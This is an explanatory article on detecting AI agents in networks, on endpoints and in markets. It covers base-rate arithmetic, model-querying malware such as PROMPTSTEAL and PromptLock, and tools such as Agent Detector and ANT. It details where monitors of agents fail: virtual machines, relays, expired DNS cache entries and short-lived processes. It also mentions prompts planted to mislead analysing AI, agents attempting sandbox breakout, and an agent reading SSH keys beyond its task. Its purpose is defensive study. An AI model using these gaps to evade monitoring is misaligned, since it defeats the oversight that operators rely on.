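# Telling AI agents apart from people and scripts in networks and markets

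## What has to be told apart, and why rare agents are hard to find

Agent detection uses the traces a client leaves on a network or in a market to try to determine whether an AI agent is controlling it. A client is anything that connects to a service, such as a browser, a program or a trading account. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads the result of each action, and its output determines the next one. A harness is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and executes its actions.

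People want to detect agents for different reasons. A shop may want to block them. A security team wants to know whether an intruder on its network will adapt to the team's response. Some services now cater to agents and want to keep out simpler programs. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, worry about simple programs that pose as agents and fill such services with junk. Most bot detectors have only sorted visitors into humans and bots, which works poorly for agents. When Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent*, trained detectors on those two classes alone, one detector classified 39.1% of real agent sessions as human.

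### Three kinds of client

A person, a script and an AI agent differ in how they arrive at their next action. A person looks at the screen, thinks and types. A script is a program that follows rules fixed in advance and calls no AI model while it runs. Most of what people call bots are scripts in this sense. An AI agent uses a model to produce each step after reading the result of the previous one, so it can act in situations nobody foresaw.

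Suppose the task is to find the login page of a company's website and try to get in. A person opens the home page, notices a link marked "Staff", guesses a name and password, and reads the error message. If the message shows that account names are employee numbers, the person looks for an employee number.

A script takes a list of likely addresses (/login, /admin and so on) and requests each in turn. If a page has a password field, the script submits pairs of names and passwords from a second list. It may contain branches, such as "if the server answers with an error, wait ten seconds", but its author wrote every branch beforehand. The sentence about employee numbers has no effect because no line of the program uses it, so the script keeps submitting names such as "admin" and "root" until the list runs out.

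With an agent, the harness fetches the home page and passes its text to the model, which requests the staff page. The harness fetches that page and passes back the result. After the first failed attempt, the model's input includes the remark about employee numbers, and its next action is probably to search for documents that contain some. Logging in is routine for agents, and was one of the ten tasks for which Choudhary and colleagues recorded Claude, Anthropic's model, operating a Chrome browser.

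The website's owner sees none of this reasoning, only telemetry, the records of a client's packets, requests, commands and page events. A single login attempt may leave the same record whoever made it. The difference shows, if at all, in how each attempt depends on the response to the last, and even that can mislead. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an intruder who was followed through the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. He tried to enter about 450 machines, using common account names such as "guest" and "field" with default passwords, and succeeded on about 5 percent of them. He was a person, but a log of his guesses would look much like that of a script, or of an agent told to work through the same list.

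### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is this an agent?" often stands in for one of four separate questions:

1. Is the client automated?
2. Does a language model take part?
3. Who operates it?
4. Is it authorised, and is it malicious?

Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, some agent operators now sign their requests cryptographically, and a website can check the signature against a public key. A valid signature is good evidence about who operates the client, but it doesn't establish that a model is involved. Xu and Li point out that a script can use an authenticated agent identity just as it can use a person's password. The choice of interface doesn't settle the matter either, because agents can use nearly all the routes into a website that people and scripts use, and scripts can use the interfaces built for agents.

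Four cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Automated? | Does a model take part? | Who operates it? | Authorised or malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person pastes in commands from a chatbot | No, a person sends each one | Yes, it proposes the commands | The person | Could be either: administrators and intruders both work this way |
| A script that a model wrote last week | Yes | Not while it runs | Whoever launched it | Depends on whose system it runs against |
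| An agent writes a script and launches it | Yes | Yes, but not while the script runs | Whoever set the agent going | Depends on the instructions and the target |
| An assistant shops for its owner | Yes, once the owner has asked | Yes | The owner, with the vendor's servers supplying instructions | The owner consents; the shop may not |

The person with the chatbot is not an AI agent, because no loop runs without them. But a model does take part by Xu and Li's definition, which requires only that its output help to interpret information, select an action or produce a response in the interaction. A defender may therefore be right to suspect a model from the content of the commands and also right to conclude from their timing that a human is involved.

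The script from last week is the reverse case. Its code may show a model's habits throughout, even in the comments, but the running program can't interpret an unexpected reply and adjust what it does next. It therefore counts as a script for a defender who wants to know how the client will respond to a new obstacle.

An agent that launches a script is harder to classify, because the correct label changes from minute to minute. The script sends a burst of a thousand identical requests. After a pause, the model changes one parameter based on the output, and a second burst follows. This is mixed operation, in which a person, a script and an AI agent share the work. In such cases it is better to label each stretch of activity, because a single label for the whole address or account will be wrong for part of the time.

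The shopping assistant is also hard to identify because it can work through the user's own browser without declaring itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. When the user asks Comet's Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, the label by which software identifies itself to a website, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart.

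The two courts in that dispute differed over the operator and the authorisation. Whether the Assistant was automated or used a model was not at issue. In March 2026 the district court found that access against a site's prohibition may break the law even where the user has given the agent permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the resulting injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed against Perplexity under either statute. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that a judge has since trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let the claims about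 iPhones and iPads proceed.

Amazon's next dispute was with Meta, whose shopping agent Muse drives a real Chromium browser. Meta's documentation gives no user-agent string for Muse, and Meta says the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". Yet Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon met a page refusing access to an unauthorised AI agent. So Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits. But the shoppers had sent Muse there on purpose, and recognising the agent didn't settle whether their permission or Amazon's counts.

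### Signatures, anomalies and decoys

Computer security had three general ways of spotting unwelcome clients long before language models existed. All three are relevant to detecting agents, though they were built to detect attacks.

Signature detection searches telemetry for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as byte sequences or request strings, that mark something already known. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) traces the strategy to the first years of intrusion detection research, in the 1980s. It is quick and can be very precise, but it detects only what someone has already catalogued. In tests that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the detection rates of signature-based systems fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. A looser signature catches more variants but raises more false alarms. For agents,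 the simplest signature is the user-agent string, but as Muse shows, this cannot identify an agent that does not send a distinctive one.

Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from what a system has learned is normal. Denning's (1987) classic model rests on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use. It works from audit records, a computer's log of who did what. It keeps a statistical profile of how each subject (such as a user) behaves towards each object (such as a file), with rules for updating the profiles and detecting departures from them. This allows a defender to notice activity that no catalogue contains, but it doesn't establish why the activity is unusual. A new employee is an anomaly, and so is a familiar one working from a hotel. An agent that does for its owner what the owner always did might not be one. Axelsson adds that a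 patient attacker can shift what the system has learned is normal until it includes the attack.

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspect. Pouget, Dacier and Debar (2003), in *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken*, credit the idea in computing to Stoll. He needed to keep an intruder connected long enough for technicians to trace the call, so his laboratory invented a set of files about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and attached alarms to them. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians finished the trace. In January 1991 another intruder tried to copy the password file of a gateway machine at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Cheswick (1992), in *An Evening with Berferd*, describes sending him a password file and then studying him for months inside a closed-off "jail". Honeypots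 are useful partly because they raise few alerts. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, contrasts ten a day with the 10,000 that a conventional system might raise. However, a honeypot records only the activity that reaches it. Contact is also evidence about whether a client is authorised, but it reveals little about what kind of client it is. A person, a scanning script and an AI agent all set off the same alarm, so the decoy needs an additional way to tell them apart.

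### Why a good test fails when agents are rare

Suppose a good test for agents flags 90% of agents (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-agents (its false-positive rate). The chance that a flagged client is an agent also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all clients that are agents.

Bayes' rule joins the three. Write p for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

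P(agent | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator counts true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms. With one agent among a million clients, the test raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of the other 999,999 clients). That is about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged client has roughly a 0.09% chance of being an agent. Ignoring p and treating an alarm as 90% or 99.9% certain is the base-rate fallacy.

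If agents instead make up 10% of clients, a million clients include 100,000 agents, and the same test flags 90,000 of them. It also raises 900 false alarms among the other 900,000 clients, so 99% of alarms are correct. The main weakness is now the 10,000 agents that the test misses, which make up about 1.1% of the clients it doesn't flag.

The same calculation is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the client is an agent than if it is not. For an alarm from this test, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. If one client in a million is an agent, an alarm raises the odds to only about 1 to 1,100, so the client is still very unlikely to be one. If one in ten is an agent, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and an alarm raises them to 100 to 1.

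Axelsson made this argument about intrusions, using the example of a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are part of an attack. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false-alarm rate. He concluded that the limiting factor for such systems is how well they suppress false alarms, and several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people will have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are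 false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

His site was imaginary and its numbers were assumptions, as he says, but the arithmetic does not depend on them. It also applies to published tests of agent detectors, which tend to use a much higher share of agents than a real website would see. Choudhary and colleagues balanced their data so that people, bots and agents each made up a third. A detector using only two features of mouse behaviour caught every agent, and 99.4% of the clients it flagged as agents were agents. With two non-agents for every agent, that precision implies a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. At one agent per million clients, the same detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms for each agent it caught. Each test set also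 held only about 300 non-agents. A detector that raised no false alarms on so few could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 1%, so a test this small cannot show that a detector is fit for use where agents are rare.

Rates also need a unit, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% per client is different from 0.1% per request. If ordinary visitors each make 200 requests, and the test runs on every request with independent errors, about 18% of those visitors will be flagged at least once.

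An obvious remedy is to give a second test to the clients that the first one flags. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the two together flag 81% of agents (0.9 × 0.9) and one in a million non-agents (0.001 × 0.001). The likelihood ratios multiply to 810,000. At one agent per million clients, an alarm from both tests is right about 45% of the time, with 1.2 false alarms for each true one, down from 1,100 with a single test. However, the pair misses 19% of agents, up from 10% with one test.

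All of this assumes that the two tests are independent within each group. Among non-agents, failing the first test must not make failing the second more likely, and among agents, being caught by the first must not make being caught by the second more likely. Suppose that one test looks for clicks without mouse movement and the other for a low rate of mouse events. A person may fail both simply because they navigate by keyboard. If a tenth of the first test's false alarms also fail the second, 100 of the 1,000 remain and the pair produces about 120 false alarms per true one. If all of them fail the second, it removes none. Choudhary and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their features. They could remove one of the most informative features and still catch every agent, because others carried the same trace of browser-automation software. Redundancy helps when a feature is missing,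 but a defender who counted each of those features as independent evidence would become far too confident.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the mix of people and scripts among the non-agents. Missing mouse movement may be hundreds of times more common among agents than among people, but about equally common among agents and scripts that drive the same browser software. It could be strong evidence of an agent on a shop's front page, where many visitors are people. On a honeypot where nearly all visitors are scripts, the ratio is close to 1, so missing mouse movement is almost no evidence of an agent.

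## Antivirus and endpoint detection: finding agents on a machine

A company that manages a laptop can see much more than a website can. It can read the files on the disk, list the running programs and see which program holds each network connection. This makes the machine, or endpoint, the most promising place to find an agent, if the agent runs there.

### How antivirus and endpoint detection work

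Antivirus software starts by checking files. When a program saves or opens a file, the scanner computes its hash, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and looks it up in a list of known malware. An attacker can defeat that check by altering one byte, so the scanner also searches the file for signatures. Analysts often write these in YARA, a language in which each rule lists patterns and a condition, such as "the first pattern and any two of the others". The scanner blocks or quarantines any file that meets the condition. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their code to hide such patterns, so many scanners unpack a file, or run it briefly in isolation, and search again.

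Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches programs after they start. A sensor records each new process, its command line and the process that started it, along with file changes and network connections. Rules then link these events. If a word processor starts a shell (a program that executes typed commands) and the shell downloads and runs a file, the sequence is suspicious even if no signature matches. A single type of record is rarely enough. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) combined five sources of host telemetry on Linux because no single source supplied everything its detectors needed.

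### Malware that asks a model for its commands

Signature matching relies on the harmful code being in the file. Some recent malware instead gets that code from a language model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation.

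PROMPTSTEAL is malware that poses as an image generator. While the victim types descriptions of pictures, it sends fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. One request is for commands that collect information about the computer and its network. Another is for commands that copy office documents and PDFs into one folder. The malware runs the returned commands without checking them and uploads the results. A scanner that searches the malware's file for the copying command won't find it, because the file contains an English request for the command instead.

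PROMPTSTEAL uses a model in this attack, but it isn't an AI agent, because the results of its commands never go back to the model. PROMPTFLUX, another program in Google's report, isn't one either. It carries a key for Google's Gemini model and requests code from Gemini that will evade antivirus software. One version requests a complete rewrite of its source every hour, so a signature that matches one copy could miss a later one. However, its author had disabled the self-updating function in code that Google examined, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network.

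PromptLock comes closer to being an agent. The security company ESET (2025) announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. A week later ESET added that the samples closely resembled a prototype built at New York University and described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025). The prototype contains prompts and a small interpreter for the programming language Lua, but no finished attack code. For each coding task, the model writes a Lua program and the prototype runs it in memory. The output then goes back to the model, which checks whether the program worked and suggests corrections. The attack's phases run in a fixed order, but within a phase each attempt depends on the result of the last. No two generated pieces of code were identical, even when the prompts were the same.

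In a case study on a simulated company server, the prototype encrypted nine files without the bulk reading and writing, or the spikes in processor activity, that usually reveal ransomware and that EDR might use to catch it when signatures fail. Raz and colleagues attribute this to the model's choice of only the most valuable files. But encrypting nine files takes little work for any program, and the monitoring also missed the write operations that the encryption must have involved. The lack of clear signs may be due as much to the monitoring and the small task as to the use of a model.

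### Hunting for prompts and keys

A program that relies on a model needs access to the model and prompts to send it. Commercial providers usually require an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes how SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for both keys and prompts.

The researchers first wrote YARA rules to detect API keys. Anthropic's current keys all begin with "sk-ant-api03", and OpenAI's contain "T3BlbkFJ", which is the word "OpenAI" in a common text encoding. They ran the rules over a year of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, and almost all the files were harmless. Many developers had probably left a key in their software by mistake. So although an embedded key is good evidence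 that a program can call a model, it is very weak evidence that the program is malware.

To narrow the results, the researchers began with the files that held the most keys, because malware may carry spares in case a provider cancels one. PROMPTSTEAL's samples contained 284 different Hugging Face keys. By searching for keys, the researchers also found MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI address that went out of use in November 2023, so it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had deployed it.

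In the second search, the researchers looked for prompts by scanning programs and scripts for the usual structure of messages to a model. They extracted the text, had another model score it for malicious intent, and read the highest-scoring prompts themselves. This worked better than sorting keys by hand, because people often state what they want in a prompt. The researchers found many offensive tools, including some for breaking into networks, but a tool for authorised security testing may contain much the same prompts as one for crime.

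Attackers can evade both searches. They can encrypt a prompt or download it after the program starts. They also don't always need a key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a public service that accepts basic requests without one. QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer in Google's report, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, so it needs a prompt but no key of its own. A prompt in a file doesn't always mean the program calls a model. FRUITSHELL, also in Google's report, contains prompts meant to mislead AI systems that analyse it.

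### Finding unapproved agents on company machines

Most agents on company laptops are probably tools that employees chose for themselves. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find the ones that a company has not approved. They divide what a defender might find into nine classes:

- command-line coding agents, such as Claude Code
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
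- assistants added to other editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers and browser extensions with agents
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to agents

They also distinguish six layers of evidence. Commercial products tend to leave traces in most of them, while a homemade agent may leave very few. Two agents on the same test machine showed this difference.

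| Layer of evidence | Claude Code | A short home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program recognised by its install path | None: it appears only as Python |
| Running processes | Starts shells | Starts a shell |
| Network | Connection to Anthropic's API | Connection to Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Editor extension, package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
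| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

A list of known products therefore misses home-made agents. Looking instead for typical behaviour, such as keeping an encrypted connection open and running commands, would also flag much ordinary software. For example, when a developer installs a package with the tool npm, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may start a shell to run the installation script.

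Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if everything observable about their behaviour, such as their process trees and the timing of their connections, is the same but their identities differ. A program's identity here means the names of the software and of the services it contacts. For example, one twin might be an agent that polls a model provider, and the other the same program polling a package index. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin. For such a pair, behaviour has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

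Some behavioural detection could still work despite this argument, because real agents may differ from other software in, for example, the delay between the end of a model's response and the next command. Canale and Soulis don't test this, and instead add the identity of the remote service to the behavioural evidence. Their main rule labels a process a probable agent if it communicates with a model and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. A chat program would normally meet only the first condition, and an npm installation only the second.

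Their program, Agent Detector, is meant to run every hour on Windows. In simplified form, each scan has five steps:

1. It lists the running processes and the network connections that each one holds.
2. It compares the remote addresses with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Windows lists connections by numerical address, so the detector looks for the matching name in the DNS cache, a temporary record of names the machine has looked up. Some providers, including Anthropic, also have address ranges of their own, which need no name.
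3. It checks whether any process in contact with a model has started a shell or interpreter.
4. It adds evidence from installed software, settings and history, using a list of 39 known tools.
5. It rates its confidence in each finding and checks the tool against the company's approved list.

If the scanner finds an unapproved tool with enough confidence, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge. It never blocks the tool or reads prompts. A scan took about 0.15 seconds.

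### How well the detector worked

The test used 12 synthetic agents. Each kept a connection open to a real model service, except one that used a local imitation, and most sent harmless commands to a shell. Their keys were invalid, so no model chose the commands. The test also included nine harmless workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks and a script that had inherited a setting pointing to a model service. Each case ran five times for about half a minute, and Agent Detector scanned three times per run. The table counts a case as flagged if Agent Detector flagged it in most of its runs.

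| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged every twin and the npm installation. The interpreter rule therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 (0.75 / 0.44). On the test computer, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

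Agent Detector got a perfect score as a standard user, but it caught two of the agents in only three out of five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on five of these cases, so those were no longer independent tests. They counted any sufficiently confident sign of AI use as a detection. The rule that links contact with a model to a shell identified 10 of the 12 agents, and the other two counted because they had contacted Anthropic's addresses. By the same standard, the detector also flagged a program that called a model but had no tools, and so was not an agent. Canale and Soulis scored that program separately, along with two other AI components.

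The test raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it covered only nine workloads on one computer, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 34%. Even a rate of 0.1% per scan would produce ten false alarms a day across 1,000 laptops that are each scanned ten times a day.

Timing is probably a greater weakness than false alarms. Many model providers share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector can recognise a provider only while its name remains in the DNS cache. In a separate experiment with four such providers, the detector could no longer recognise any of the connections after 295 seconds, though all remained open. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that held a single connection open for an hour. Canale and Soulis also ran 40 scans at random intervals on an agent that worked intermittently. They detected it in 15 scans, but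 only four of those caught the connection and the shell together. They missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan.

Continuous recording would close part of this gap. Microsoft's Sysmon tool can log each new process and its DNS lookups, so a rule could flag any process that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell. This approach would catch short-lived agents without relying on the DNS cache, but Canale and Soulis did not test it. It would also produce far more data than an hourly scan.

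### Local models, virtual machines and permitted assistants

An agent that uses a model on the same machine may make no outside connections. Agent Detector found the one in the test because the imitation model server used the standard port of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, but both behavioural rules missed it. A local model would be harder to find if it used an unusual port and ran in software that isn't in the catalogue. Malware has so far relied mainly on cloud models, but *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) examines whether a small model could be built into the malware, which would remove the need for a key or a call to a provider.

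A remote model can also go unrecognised. One test agent reached its model through a relay, a server that passes requests on under a different name. The relay was not in the catalogue, and its address was written into the agent's code. Agent Detector missed the agent. The behavioural rules flagged it, but they flagged the harmless twins in the same way.

Virtual machines are a more basic obstacle. Canale and Soulis ran an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine built into Windows, and none of the four detectors detected it. Its processes and connections did not appear in the tables that Windows keeps. Containers, which isolate programs in a similar way, can hide an agent too. The company would need to put a sensor inside the virtual machine or container, or look for the agent's traffic on the network.

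A permitted coding assistant is easy to find because its normal work involves contacting a model and starting shells all day. Putting it on an approved list prevents needless alarms, but detecting it then gives no evidence of whether it is being misused. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring agents in companies, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a work ticket. The agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines, and sends a web request. EDR can record the file access and the connection, but not the instruction that makes them look suspicious. *ADR*'s sensor therefore also collects the agent's intermediate reasoning, so that an analyst can compare the task with the actions. This requires access to the agent's own records, which a company may have for its approved tools but is unlikely to have for an intruder's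 agent.

QUIETVAULT shows why that matters. The company may have approved the AI tools that QUIETVAULT uses to search for secrets, and their names, signatures and connections to the provider would all look normal even though the instructions come from the malware.

### When the agent runs elsewhere

Endpoint detection of agents is weakest when an attacker runs the agent on another computer and sends only its commands to the victim's machine. The prompts, the API key and the connection to the model provider stay on the attacker's side. The victim's machine may record a remote login, a shell and a series of commands, just as it would if a person or a script had sent them. Scanning that machine for agents would find none because the agent isn't running there.

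People already use models this way, from outside the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used Gemini for help with several stages of an intrusion, from studying targets to moving between machines and taking data out. In that case a person consulted the model, but an agent could send the commands itself without any extra software on the victim's machine. EDR may still recognise the commands as an attack, but a defender would have to judge from their content, order and timing whether a model chose them.

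### Which questions endpoint evidence answers

Endpoint evidence is more useful for determining whether a language model is involved than for answering the other three questions about a client. A process that contacts a known model service and also starts shells is probably an agent, and an embedded prompt may show what a program would use a model to do. A clean scan is much weaker evidence, since the agent may be remote, inside a virtual machine or inactive during the scan.

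The process tree also helps to show whether a client is automated, because it records which program started each command, but it can't settle the question for commands that arrive over a remote connection. The records identify a machine and a user account, but the account's owner may not be the person controlling the client. PROMPTSTEAL's victims started it themselves, believing it was an image generator. A legitimate AI tool may also be running without anyone using it. Canale and Soulis found two such background services on their own test computer.

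An approved list shows whether the company permits a tool, but not whether it permits what the tool is doing. EDR can sometimes detect that the action itself is malicious, regardless of whether a person, a script or an agent took it.

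## Intrusion detection: what network traffic reveals

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic instead of files and processes. It needs no sensor on the machine, so it can monitor traffic from the virtual machines and containers that hide agents from an endpoint scanner. The information it can provide about an agent depends mostly on its position in the network.

A defender on the network where an agent runs can record both the agent's exchanges with its model and its actions, while a defender on the target's network can record only the actions. If an agent on a rented server tries to log in to a company's website, the hosting company can see traffic between the server and a model provider, but the website's owner sees only a few page requests. Most of the research concerns the agent's own network, which a company can monitor when it is looking for its employees' agents but not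 when it faces an outside intruder.

### What encryption leaves visible

Agents normally reach remote models over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS hides the content of a message, but anyone who carries the traffic can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet, the small unit in which networks send data. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation between the sizes before and after encryption:

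size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

Many model services also stream their responses, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. A long token makes a larger packet than a short one, and a token that takes longer to produce arrives after a longer gap. An observer can't read the response but can see the packet sizes and the gaps. Some providers now obscure this pattern by sending several tokens together or padding packets to a fixed set of sizes.

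An agent's work adds a larger pattern. One cycle looks roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task and the results so far. The observer sees a burst, which is a run of packets in one direction, going to the provider.
2. After a pause, the model's response streams back as a burst in the other direction. It names the tool to use next.
3. The harness runs the tool. Fetching a web page causes a DNS lookup and a download from another address. Reading a local file causes no network traffic.
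4. The harness sends the tool's result to the model in another outgoing burst, and the next cycle begins.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, matched recorded traffic to agents' logs and found bursts near the start of each such step. The traffic pattern also depends on how the harness implements its tools. Claude Code downloads web pages directly, but its web searches run on the provider's servers, so most of the traffic during a search goes to the provider.

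Bursts in network traffic can reveal which model produced it. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and trained a classifier to identify the model from the traffic. It was right 97.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 94.2% using features of the bursts alone, but only 30.2% using the total volume and direction of traffic. The researchers ran all ten models on their own server, so the traffic lacked much of the variation that a busy commercial service would add.

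### AgentPrint: identifying a particular agent

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify agents rather than models. Their system, AgentPrint, analyses a browser's traffic while it uses custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people have set up with their own instructions and tools. The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs for AgentPrint to recognise and collected 7,311 recordings of their traffic. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes travelling each way in each slice, and feeds the counts to a neural network.

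Zhang and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of recordings labelled as a given agent that really came from it. Recall is the share of that agent's recordings that the system labels correctly, so it is a detection rate. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both measures are high. The figures below are averages over the agents, with each agent counting equally.

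| Agents the user may visit | Primary-flow: only traffic between the user and the agent service | Mixed-flow: all traffic during the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored agents only (closed-world) | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Monitored and other agents (open-world) | 0.812 | 0.848 |

Mixed-flow traffic includes files that the browser loads from other companies and pages that the user opens from links in the response. This traffic helps identify agents because some send their users to distinctive sites. Agents with unusual tools were the easiest to identify, and AgentPrint often confused general-purpose agents that mostly wrote text. The researchers excluded GPTs that used no special tools and discarded short, text-only conversations, which probably raised the scores, but they also gave agents with similar functions the same prompts to make the task harder.

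The open-world test doesn't show whether AgentPrint would work on ordinary traffic, despite the small drop in performance. The other agents were also custom GPTs on the same service, 166 in all, and the test included no ordinary browsing or scripts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer already knows when a conversation with the service begins, for example from the provider's addresses. AgentPrint therefore helps identify which agent someone is using once the observer knows that they are using one. It uses traffic from the user's conversation with the agent, not from the agent's own tool calls, which OpenAI's servers make where the observer can't see them.

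### Whisper Leak: finding a rare topic

McDonald and Bar Or tried to pick out conversations about one topic from many others, which is closer to the problem of finding a rare agent. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to 28 commercial models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses.

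They then projected the results to a network where only one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering. In this projection, the best classifier for 17 of the 28 models found 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

The projection goes further than the data can support. A classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated test questions could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.026%. That would mean about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with at most 0.2 correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or would need far more unrelated conversations to rule this out.

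### ANT: high accuracy with most attacks missed

ANT (Agent Network Traffic) covers everything that an agent's own machine sends and receives, whereas AgentPrint and Whisper Leak analyse what a user exchanges with a service. For ANT, Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 episodes, each an agent's attempt at one task. The agents used three coding harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code) with five models. Most of the 20 kinds of task were harmless, such as fixing bugs or answering questions. Three involved misuse: writing attack code, trying to break out of a restricted environment, and attacking a deliberately vulnerable web shop.

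The researchers tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on these recordings. Eight came from website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site someone is visiting by analyzing encrypted traffic. Every method had an accuracy above 0.900 at separating malicious from benign episodes, but seven found fewer than half of the malicious ones.

Both results are possible because malicious episodes were rare in the test set. This is how FlowLens, one of the 13 methods, classified its 209 episodes:

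| | Labelled malicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 malicious episodes | 4 | 16 |
| 189 benign episodes | 0 | 189 |

FlowLens classified 193 of the 209 episodes correctly, an accuracy of 0.923, but it caught only 4 of the 20 malicious ones, a recall of 0.2. A program that labelled every episode benign would have an accuracy of 0.904 without catching anything. AWF, another of the 13 methods, has that same accuracy. It found three malicious episodes but must have raised three false alarms. The F1 score reflects FlowLens's weakness better, at only 0.333 despite perfect precision.

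Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four of the methods caught nearly every attack on the web shop but none of the episodes involving attack code or an attempted breakout. An attack on a website produces scans and unusual requests, which alter the traffic. Once encryption hides the text, the traffic from writing attack code looks much like the traffic from writing any other code.

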